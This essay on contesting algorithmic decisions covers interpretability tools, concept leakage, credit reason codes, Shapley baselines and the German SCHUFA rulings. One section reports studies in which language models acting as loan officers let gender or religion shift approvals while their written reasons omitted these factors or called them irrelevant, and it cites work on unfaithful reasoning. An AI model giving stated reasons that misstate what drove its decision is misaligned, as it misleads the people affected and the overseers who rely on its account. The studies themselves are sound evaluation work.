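Finding a property in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network has learned it, let alone used it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated artificial data from two known quantities and passed it through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly, as well as it could from a trained network. If a network is large enough, most simple facts about its input can be recovered from some combination of its activations, even without training.

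A probe can also be run in reverse to measure how much of the variation in the network's activations the known quantities explain. In a network of 1,024 units, they explained 99 percent after one kind of training and only about 20 percent with random weights. This measure distinguishes a fact that dominates the representation from one that is merely present. It does not show a claimant how the fact affected her score, because a network can represent a fact prominently without using it in the decision.

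The direct way to test whether a category affected a decision is to change the category and run the rest of the model again. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models that caption an image and then classify it from the caption alone. For the 20 classes that each model confused most often, the researchers added one concept from the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, including a rise from 60.6 to 72.8 percent on one set of flower photographs. The concepts influenced the decisions, but the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the flowers after the correction. An agency could run the same experiment on past claims by resetting "undeclared household member" and counting how many flags disappear.

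Sparse autoencoders scored about the same as partly random controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on language models with versions in which some of the weights were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The controls scored 0.87 for how well people or software could interpret their features, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making a targeted change to the model's output. If these controls can also produce plausible names and successful edits, then neither result shows that a sparse autoencoder has found the categories the model uses.

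The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four leading designs all reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common features and missed the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for contesting decisions, because people whom a general pattern fits badly are often unusual.

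*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly discouraging practical result: adding autoencoder features to a set of simpler probing methods did not consistently beat the simpler methods alone. For an agency that already knows which property it wants to check, an ordinary probe is the better choice. The autoencoder's remaining advantage is that it may suggest categories nobody had thought of, which someone then has to test by other means.

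### Whether the names cover most of the decision

The bottleneck example assumed that the decision used the three concepts and nothing else. Real bottleneck models often let other information through, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network has learned that claims from the woman's district are more often flagged, and that this adds 0.6 to her score without belonging to any of the three concepts. Her original score was then 1.55, with a probability of 0.82. She disproves the household member as before, and the score becomes

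−0.45 + 0.6 = 0.15,

which is a probability of 0.54. The agency accepts her evidence, corrects the concept and flags her anyway. The correction had a large effect on the probability, so the model would do well on a test that looked only at whether the concept matters. To get below the threshold she would also have to show that her papers were complete, which would bring the probability to 0.49. Nothing in the notice would tell her why her first answer had not been enough.

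Leakage arises because a concept value such as 0.7 can encode information beyond the concept itself. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies. Treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the model's concepts. The model can learn to encode that information in its value for tumour grade. When a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes in a way unrelated to the grade.

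Their measure of leakage compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c. In simplified notation, the leakage from the outcome y into one concept is

[I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y),

or zero if this is negative. Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If the predicted value reveals more about the outcome than the true concept could, the surplus must have come from somewhere else.

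An agency that tests a model only for accuracy can miss this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on the same artificial table. Both predicted the outcome correctly 99 percent of the time and got more than 99 percent of the concepts right. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with the true one, the first model was as accurate as a decision stage trained on true concepts could be, and the second fell 30 percentage points short of that. Across eight datasets, the leakage measure had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with this shortfall, so it is a useful warning but does not replace correcting the concepts and checking the results.

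Designers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and converting each concept to a yes or no before the decision. In the example, the first two concepts would become 1 and the third 0, for a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Disproving the household member would lower the probability to 0.38, and the concept values would have no decimals that could encode a district. However, the model could no longer distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a less drastic remedy, in which training penalises each value for carrying information about anything besides its own concept.

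*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to be accurate, and that it can still respond properly to corrections as long as they don't erase the leaked information. That is a good argument for a doctor who wants the best prediction after correcting a mistake, but a claimant needs to know what she still has to answer. If an agency keeps the leaked information, it should show what that information contributes on a separate line of the calculation, and a reviewer should set aside any flag that the named concepts would not have produced by themselves. Under that rule the woman in the example would win, because her named concepts come to only 0.39.

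Elhadri and colleagues could not extract a rule for every sparse autoencoder feature, but all active features contribute to the prediction, including those without rules. A lender that disclosed only the features with rules would leave out some of what contributed to its decision.

### Whether the category survives retraining

The model that made a decision, or the tool used to name its categories, may change before the hearing. Changing the tool alone can change the list of categories. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders, one such tool, that were trained on the same language model and data but from different random starting values. In the largest model studied, the two autoencoders shared just 30 percent of their features. Two experts who each trained an autoencoder by the same procedure could therefore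 produce largely different lists of categories for the same decision.

Features that appeared in only one autoencoder could still have convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a set of features usefully divides up a model's representations but is not a complete list of what the model uses.

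The share of an autoencoder's features that reappear across training runs depends on technical settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three settings on a small language model. When they allowed 64 features to be active at a time, 64 percent of the features appeared in all three runs. At 128, 56 percent did, and at 256, 3 percent did. An engineer might choose among these settings to get a better reconstruction without knowing that the choice also affects whether the feature for a category will reappear in another run.

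The features that do recur seem to matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable ones more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. An agency could therefore train several autoencoders and include in its notices only the features that appear in nearly all of them. Lim and colleagues offer a method that takes less computation, predicting from a single run which features will recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. All of these experiments used text, so the percentages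 may be quite different for benefits or credit records.

Concept activation vectors vary too, because they depend on a random set of comparison cases. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the vector is inversely proportional to the number of these cases. The TCAV score often does not stabilise in the same way, because it measures the share of people with a positive sensitivity, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign between runs however precise the estimate of the vector is. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The first score would mean that a concept such as "female" counted against applicants, and the second that it had no consistent effect. They recommend averaging many runs, which stabilises the score for the group but still gives no dependable answer about a person whose sensitivity is near zero.

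A probe for a clearly defined category can apparently keep working when the deciding model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes trained on base models from four families to two later versions of each model, one retrained for reasoning and one for chat. The probes remained about as good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, although the direction that represented harmfulness had turned by up to 35 degrees. An agency that retrains its model yearly, as Rotterdam did, would still have to check the probe each time.

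### Whether a layperson can find the error

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that tested bottleneck models with 705 members of the public. In the first, participants judged whether each of ten emails was fraudulent. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure" or "reply request", and some could change the concepts and see a new answer. The researchers chose the emails so that the model was wrong about two of the ten.

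When the model got an email wrong, people who saw the concepts judged it correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. The concepts evidently helped people notice mistakes, though they still missed about a third of them. Being able to change the concepts brought no further benefit, and 31 of the 87 people who could change them never did.

In the second study, participants told two species of sparrow apart by visible traits such as a striped chest. They answered correctly 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. Some of this difference may come from more motivated participants making more changes. But the traits were also easier to check than the concepts in the email study, because people can see whether a chest has stripes, while "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. People corrected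 33 percent of wrongly detected traits in the bird study and 22 percent of wrongly detected concepts in the email study. For a benefits notice, this favours concepts like "undeclared household member" over ones like "evasive answers".

A claimant has one advantage over these participants: she knows her own life, whereas they were judging other people's emails and photographs of birds. But she may have more to check. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading people, while an applicant who received 19 rules from the credit model of Elhadri and colleagues, averaging 2.9 conditions each, would have about 55 conditions to check. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) notes that a system people must question step by step may be impractical for many of them, although its lay participants did intervene more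 when the model was inaccurate. An agency should therefore print the detected concepts in the notice, with the evidence beside each, so that people don't have to look for them in a separate tool.

### Language models' inferences and stated reasons

A language model that handles claims can also pick up facts about a person that no form asked for, and it can write fluent reasons that have little to do with the decision.

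*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot with a panel showing the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the system attributes to the user, and its percentage confidence in each. The user can set a value, for example by changing gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. A claimant who asked such a chatbot about hardship payments might find that it had classed her as well off, correct this, and see whether the advice changed. She could correct only the four attributes the designers chose to display.

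Later systems can draw on much more than the conversation. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes asking language models for a person's gender, age group and socioeconomic status ("low", "middle" or "high"), given only a username or a profile link. A claimant categorized this way could check every entry in her file and find nothing wrong, because the category came from her posts. The agency would have to keep a record of each page the model had read about her.

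The written reasons are harder to deal with because they look like what a claimant needs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasons mention the factors that change a decision. They had seven language models from 2025 act as loan officers and made two versions of each synthetic application, differing in a single detail, such as a sentence about religion. They looked for details that had a statistically significant effect on approvals but were cited in the written reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

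Five models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and their reasons mostly did not mention gender. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one such pair, both versions of the application had the same debt-to-income ratio. The refusal described the ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval stated that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. An applicant who received that refusal would have prepared an appeal about her debts, although they did not explain the difference between the two decisions.

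A stated reason may mention a detail but still misstate its effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models, and in loan cases described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". But its approvals shifted by 2.1 points with gender. These effects are small, and not every unmentioned influence is improper, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. Still, a refused applicant can't tell from the stated reason whether her gender changed the decision.

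Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the application. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and check whether the answer changes. If a serious mistake in a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Estimates of how often written reasoning is faithful vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in 1 to 20 percent of cases, and work by Young in which twelve open-weight models scored between 39.7 and 89.9 percent.

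The evidence is also mixed on whether training a model to reason makes its stated reasons more faithful. *Lie to Me* cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, while *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one in which rewarding correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one reasoning model with a counterpart and found the same number of unmentioned influences in both. An agency therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model gives more faithful reasons.

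In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A clear account from a language model of its own decision does not necessarily meet that standard. To support the account, the agency would have to rerun the person's application with the stated reason removed, and again with other details changed, and show that the decision depends on the reason given in the letter.

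### Interpretable models or explanations of opaque ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model. Any simpler explanation, including the output of methods like LIME, must be wrong for some people, and an affected person cannot know whether she is one of them. The experiments on leakage and on sparse autoencoders strengthen this argument because they show that explanations can pass the usual checks and still mislead.

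Those who would rather explain a stronger model than use a readable one reply that a less accurate model also wrongs people, most of whom never appeal. An opaque model that makes fewer mistakes may do more good than a readable one whose mistakes are easier to find. This argument depends on how much less accurate readable models are. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies of this question. Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 biopharmaceutical problems and found a limited loss of accuracy for the interpretable ones. Bell and colleagues studied real policy problems and found no direct trade-off, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Rotterdam's model illustrates this second finding, because a person can read any one of its decision trees but not all 500.

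Recent results on tabular data, which most benefits and credit decisions use, suggest that making a model inspectable reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compared models on 55 datasets. Three inspectable versions of one network were right in 82.8 to 82.9 percent of cases, and the best opaque version in 83.3 percent. The inspectable versions show how much weight each known case had in a prediction, so an applicant could see which past borrowers counted against her. But the network still measures the similarity between cases with a list of 512 numbers, so she might not learn why it rated her as similar to them.

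The best opaque version was 83.33 percent accurate, and the most accurate of the three inspectable versions was 82.88 percent accurate. In a batch of 10,000 decisions, the inspectable version would therefore make 1,712 mistakes instead of 1,667, a difference of 45. Suppose half of the 1,712 go against the person. If clearer reasons helped people get 45 more of those 856 harmful mistakes corrected than they otherwise would, about one in nineteen, the inspectable version would leave no more mistakes uncorrected than the opaque one. That depends on whether people receive the reasons and act on them, and whether a reviewer listens.

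On the credit data used by Elhadri and colleagues, even logistic regression, an old and simple method that adds up weighted facts, came close to XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees. XGBoost had an F1 score of 0.716 (a measure of accuracy that gives good and bad borrowers equal importance), logistic regression scored 0.701, and the network with the sparse autoencoder scored 0.700. With only 1,000 cases, differences of this size may be partly chance. Simple methods can be much less accurate on other data. On a large dataset about types of forest in the same paper, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.844.

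*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that the best choice depends on the data, and that methods which search for especially simple models take significantly longer to train. A few more hours of computing is reasonable for a model that will be used to judge thousands of people. Lenders have already used points-based scores, which anyone can add up, for decades.

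Rudin's argument is stronger for decisions made from tables of recorded facts. An agency or lender that wants an opaque model should have to show, on its own cases, how many harmful mistakes it prevents compared with the best readable alternative. Her position is harder to apply to letters, scanned documents and photographs, because readable models work poorly on raw text or pixels. A concept bottleneck is a reasonable compromise for these inputs. An opaque network extracts a few yes-or-no facts that the claimant can check, such as whether a payslip is missing, and a short published formula makes the decision from those facts alone.

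## Giving reasons for a credit score

Even when a lender uses a points-based score, a refused applicant rarely sees the points. In the United States she gets an adverse action notice, a letter with a few short reasons such as "length of residence". Scoring software usually picks these from a numbered list, so lenders call them reason codes. In Germany she may have to ask the credit agency for an explanation, and in October 2026 the country's highest civil court decided when the agency must give her one.

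### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

Two federal statutes apply when a lender refuses credit. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must either state its specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and giving more than four is unlikely to help her.

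A lender also may not leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. The interpretation's example is the age of the applicant's car, which the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. This helps someone disputing a learned category, since the lender cannot replace an odd factor with one that sounds more reasonable.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess the missing words there, but "number of accounts" is harder because a learned model might penalise people for having too many or too few. An applicant who guesses wrong will send evidence that makes her case worse.

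The second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers the files that credit agencies keep. If a refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the lender must name the agency and disclose the score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score, normally up to four, in order of their effect. The lender must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate in it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that a lender must also give notice when it refuses credit, or charges more for it, because of information about the applicant, such as her character or way of life, that came from certain other third parties.

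The Federal Reserve and FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law) quote a Senate committee that called the notice the "primary tool" in the FCRA for discovering mistakes in credit reports. The committee worried that lenders were making the notice obsolete by offering people with poor credit histories worse terms instead of refusing them, which generally didn't require a notice. Congress responded by creating a separate notice for people who are charged more because of their credit reports.

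The FCRA lets an applicant dispute what is in her file, but not how much it counts. She can prove that she opened her first credit card in 2012, not 2021, but she has no similar procedure for arguing that the age of a card is a poor predictor of whether she will repay. She may also receive two different lists of reasons, because the lender's reasons for refusing her need not match the factors that lowered her credit score. If the lender refused her because of her income, correcting the card's date will improve her score but won't get her the loan.

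### What remains of the guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them, and that it may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details about the shops or the goods.

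The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that it should reinstate even lawful guidance only if that guidance is needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

The withdrawn circulars interpreted duties that are still in the statute and in Regulation B. The regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, contains a sample refusal form with a checklist, and a lender that uses it properly meets the duty to give reasons. But under the appendix, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender actually used a different one. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argued that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and listed them by statute for that purpose (NCLC 2025). Applicants have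 lost the regulator's view of how specific a reason must be. A lender can now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a judge would have to decide that from the general wording of the regulation.

A new rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the rule leaves the section on adverse action notices unchanged. The rule removes the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new interpretation, a neutral criterion is discriminatory only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone intentionally designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

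Having to prove intent is a serious obstacle to disputing a learned category, because nobody designed the category. Suppose a notice lists "length of residence" as the main reason, and an applicant shows that this factor excludes far more people of one national origin than others. Under the old test, the lender would have had to justify the factor. Now the applicant would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate, although the lender may never have noticed the pattern. Showing that the lender knew about the pattern and kept using the factor would help her, but it would not be enough on its own to prove intent.

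The CFPB argues that the wording of ECOA never covered effects. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court read the same words, "on the basis of", to cover effects in employment law, and that regulators had read ECOA this way for about 50 years. Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside. Mortgage applicants can still bring claims about effects under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow such claims for other kinds of credit.

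### How a baseline selects the reasons

A factor can lower a credit score only in comparison with something else, called the baseline. Whoever writes the scoring software has to choose the baseline, and that choice can change the reasons an applicant receives.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 400 points. A woman gets 380.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
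|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 40 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 30 | 120 | 45 | 35 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 60 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Past defaults | 250 | 250 | 235 | 240 |
| Total | 380 | 560 | 445 | 405 |

She is 90 points below the maximum for her oldest card, 60 below for her address and 30 below for enquiries, so her letter gives the card as the first reason. Compared with the average applicant, she is 40 points behind on her address, 25 on enquiries and 15 on the card. Her address is now the first reason, and the card is third because hardly anyone has a card old enough to earn the full 120 points. Compared with people who narrowly passed, she is 20 points behind on enquiries, 10 on her address and 5 on the card, so the letter lists enquiries first.

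The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. A lender may compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. A lender would have trouble justifying measurement from the maximum here, because that method ranks first the factor that both official methods rank last. But the two official methods rank different factors first, so the lender could lawfully tell the same woman that her main problem was either her address or her enquiries.

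When a model has four factors, changing the baseline changes only their order. An applicant usually still gets four reasons when the model has a hundred factors, so the baseline also determines which factors she hears about. Her file might show that she moved in last year when she actually moved in nine years ago, and she would have no reason to check it if the letter mentioned her card and enquiries but not her address.

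The comparison with people who barely passed is the most useful of the three for contesting a refusal, because it shows how she differs from people who got the loan. The maximum is better for long-term advice on improving a score. But a lender with a simple points table could avoid choosing by printing the table, with her points next to the maximum and the averages. She could then see where a correction would gain her the 20 points she needs.

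### Shapley values for learned models

A learned model has no points table, since the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Many developers therefore use Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among contributors that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for game theory. The software starts with a baseline applicant, replaces one detail at a time with the real person's, and records how the score changes. The order of the replacements can affect these changes, so the software averages the change for each detail over all possible orders.

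Let v(S) be the score when the factors in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. With n factors in total, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i is added to them. All the values together add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

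In a points table, the order in which factors are added makes no difference, so a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline's. The gaps in the earlier example are Shapley values with the sign reversed, so the method has the same problem of choosing a baseline.

Now suppose a learned model gives 445 points to a baseline applicant who has been at her address for years and has made few enquiries. A recent move alone would lower the score to 435, and many enquiries alone would lower it to 425. Both together lower it to 380. If the software changes the address first, the move costs 10 points. If it changes the enquiries first, the move then costs 425 − 380 = 45. The Shapley values are

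address: −(10 + 45) / 2 = −27.5,

enquiries: −(20 + 55) / 2 = −37.5,

which add up to the full loss of 65 points. The letter would put enquiries first and the address second.

The letter would not show that the combination lowered her score by 35 points more than the two factors did separately. In effect, the model has learned a category of people who have just moved and are looking for credit, and scores them as especially risky. She might have a good explanation, for instance that she moved for a better-paid job and was comparing prices for furniture. But she could not tell from a list of separate factors that the combination needed explaining. A lender can test pairs of factors and state a combination as one reason when it has a large effect of its own.

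Changing the baseline affects these values too. If the applicant is compared with a settled one who has also made many enquiries, the starting score is 425, the address accounts for the whole 45-point loss, and the letter no longer mentions enquiries.

Another choice is how the software fills in the factors it hasn't yet replaced. Drawing each value separately from past applicants can create people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old who has held a card for 15 years, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless. The software can instead draw values that are typical of people who resemble the applicant. But it can then attribute part of a low score to a factor that the model never uses, because that factor is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that put such a factor in a notice would violate the rule that reasons must describe factors actually scored.

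Twenty factors can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders, so software often estimates each factor's value from a sample of them. When two factors have similar values, a second run could rank them differently. The lender should keep the baseline, the method and the calculated values with the application, and check whether the leading reasons stay the same under other sensible choices of baseline and method.

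### The German rulings of October 2026

The German litigation began with a letter of 4 October 2023, in which SCHUFA, the credit agency from the 2023 EU judgment on when a score counts as a decision, sent a man the data it held on him. The letter included a table of every score that SCHUFA had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in answers to the same bank. A separate "base score" put it at 20.22 percent, and the letter did not explain the differences.

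*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes how SCHUFA sorted the data behind such figures into types, including past defaults, credit activity over the last year, amount of credit in use and length of credit history. The table gave a risk rating for each type. The parties disagreed about how much each type affected the scores.

The man sued for an explanation, but the court in Chemnitz rejected that claim. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value. SCHUFA appealed, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set the order aside and sent the case back to Dresden, along with three similar ones. SCHUFA had formally won and, as Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, doesn't have to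 provide any more information for now, but the court's reasons were much less favourable to it.

The judges held that SCHUFA has to explain a score only if it harmed the person, meaning that a company relied heavily on it in a decision about a contract with them. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected the claimant. The judges' condition could exclude the base score, which is the one a person is most likely to know, because SCHUFA says that it calculates this score only to inform consumers and never sends it to companies.

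A refused applicant can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the judges reduced what she has to prove. She has to show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, decided against her at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had required applicants to prove more. SCHUFA's side argued that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

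Where this right applies, SCHUFA's letters from 2023 do not satisfy it. In them, SCHUFA listed the types of data and rated each from "++" to "−−". According to Pfitzer, it must also explain the criteria behind those ratings, how it weights the types against one another, and obvious discrepancies such as the widely differing scores for one bank. The judges followed the EU court's 2025 judgment on the limits of this duty and on how to weigh trade secrets, and they rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret.

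The man had also asked about the informative value of his score. The judges found that term too vague and held that the GDPR does not entitle anyone to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. A person can therefore learn that the length of her credit history counted heavily against her, but she cannot use this right to find out how well it predicts default. She would need both pieces of information to dispute what a category means.

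"Most strongly" was also too vague, so the claimants now have to reword their requests. An earlier judgment suggests a more exact wording. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had repeatedly been refused bank loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. The regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to state, for each piece of data, what her score would have been without it. If several similar entries made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to leave them out together and report the combined effect. The court also awarded her €3,000 because the opaque process had made her feel powerless.

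This instruction is clear, but the result still depends on the baseline. If the woman with 380 points is rescored without her oldest card and the software gives her no points for that factor, her score falls to 350, so the card appears to have helped her. If the software instead gives her the average of 45 points, her score rises to 395 and the card appears to have harmed her. An order of this kind should also specify how the agency is to score the missing factor.

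### A right that arises only after a refusal

SCHUFA presented the rulings as a success. The harshest criticism of them comes from Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"). She welcomes the presumption, which she compares to inferring lightning from thunder, but objects that people who simply want to know how SCHUFA weighs their data have no right to find out until they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, the judges have reduced a right of self-determination to a means of limiting damage afterwards.

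Her objection is strong for people who are planning something important. Someone who will need a mortgage next year would like to find a mistake in their placement now, and applying for credit just to be refused could leave another enquiry on their record. But the provision the claimants relied on applies to automated decisions with significant effects, so the judges had limited room to extend it. The general right of access still gives people their data and scores, even if they haven't been refused credit.

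American lenders also send notices only after a decision, but they have to tell the applicant the reasons without her having to sue. The man in the German case received his letter in 2023 and three years later still had no explanation. Even a favourable presumption does little for most people if they have to go to court to benefit from it.

### Section 37a

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, came into force on 20 November 2026. It was meant partly to settle the law after the EU judgment of 2023, which had left it doubtful whether German law contained a valid exception for scores that decide contracts. The court in Bayreuth had found that there was no valid exception. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, the section is the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. It sets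 more specific requirements for transparency, for making scores understandable and for the data that agencies may use. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

A draft from early 2026 banned address data without exception, and the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the draft failed to provide legal certainty. Address data can let an agency judge people by how their neighbours pay. SCHUFA told the court in Bayreuth that it does this only when it has no other information, and that it had not done so with the claimant. But a ban raises the question of whether address data includes how long someone has lived at an address, or only the place itself.

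An earlier version of section 37a lapsed with the previous parliament. It would have entitled people to the weights of the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and to an account of the score's informative value. The Federal Court of Justice later found both phrases too vague in a claim. Anyone relying on section 37a should use the enacted wording and check when SCHUFA calculated the score. The four cases in Dresden are about letters from 2023, so they won't test the new section directly.

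### What people dispute when they know the criteria

SCHUFA had replaced the disputed scores by the time of the rulings. According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it introduced a new method on 17 March 2026. The new score uses twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999, with higher numbers meaning better credit. Before the launch, Particle.news reported in *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access* that consumers would be able to see their score for free, along with the entries that affected it and how changes in their behaviour would alter it.

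People kept complaining, and knowing the criteria let them make more specific complaints. vzbv analysed cases that local consumer advice centres had recorded between March and May 2026. The cases show what kinds of objection people raise, and these match the four disputes that Pepita Ceelie could have had with Rotterdam. As vzbv warns, the cases do not show how common any problem is, because advisers select them for being striking.

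The first kind is about recorded facts. One man believed that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his current address. He reported that SCHUFA would correct the date only if he paid for and supplied an official certificate, and that it did not tell him where its information came from. He knew more than the man with the 2023 letter, because he knew which criterion was affected and what would prove his point.

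Another man disputed his placement. He had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of only 695. SCHUFA does not record people's savings, so his objection rests on a fact that the model was never given, like Yaojun's thalassemia in the hospital example. Correcting his file would not help, so he would have to show the bank his savings and hope that somebody there could override the score.

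Many of the objections were about whether the criteria indicated credit risk. One criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card, and a consumer asked whether living on credit for longer was supposed to make him a better risk. Another suspected that rewarding people for keeping a card for 15 years mainly benefited the banks. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks. Others believed they had lost points for changing bank accounts to avoid fees or for switching to cheaper providers, which they considered financially sensible.

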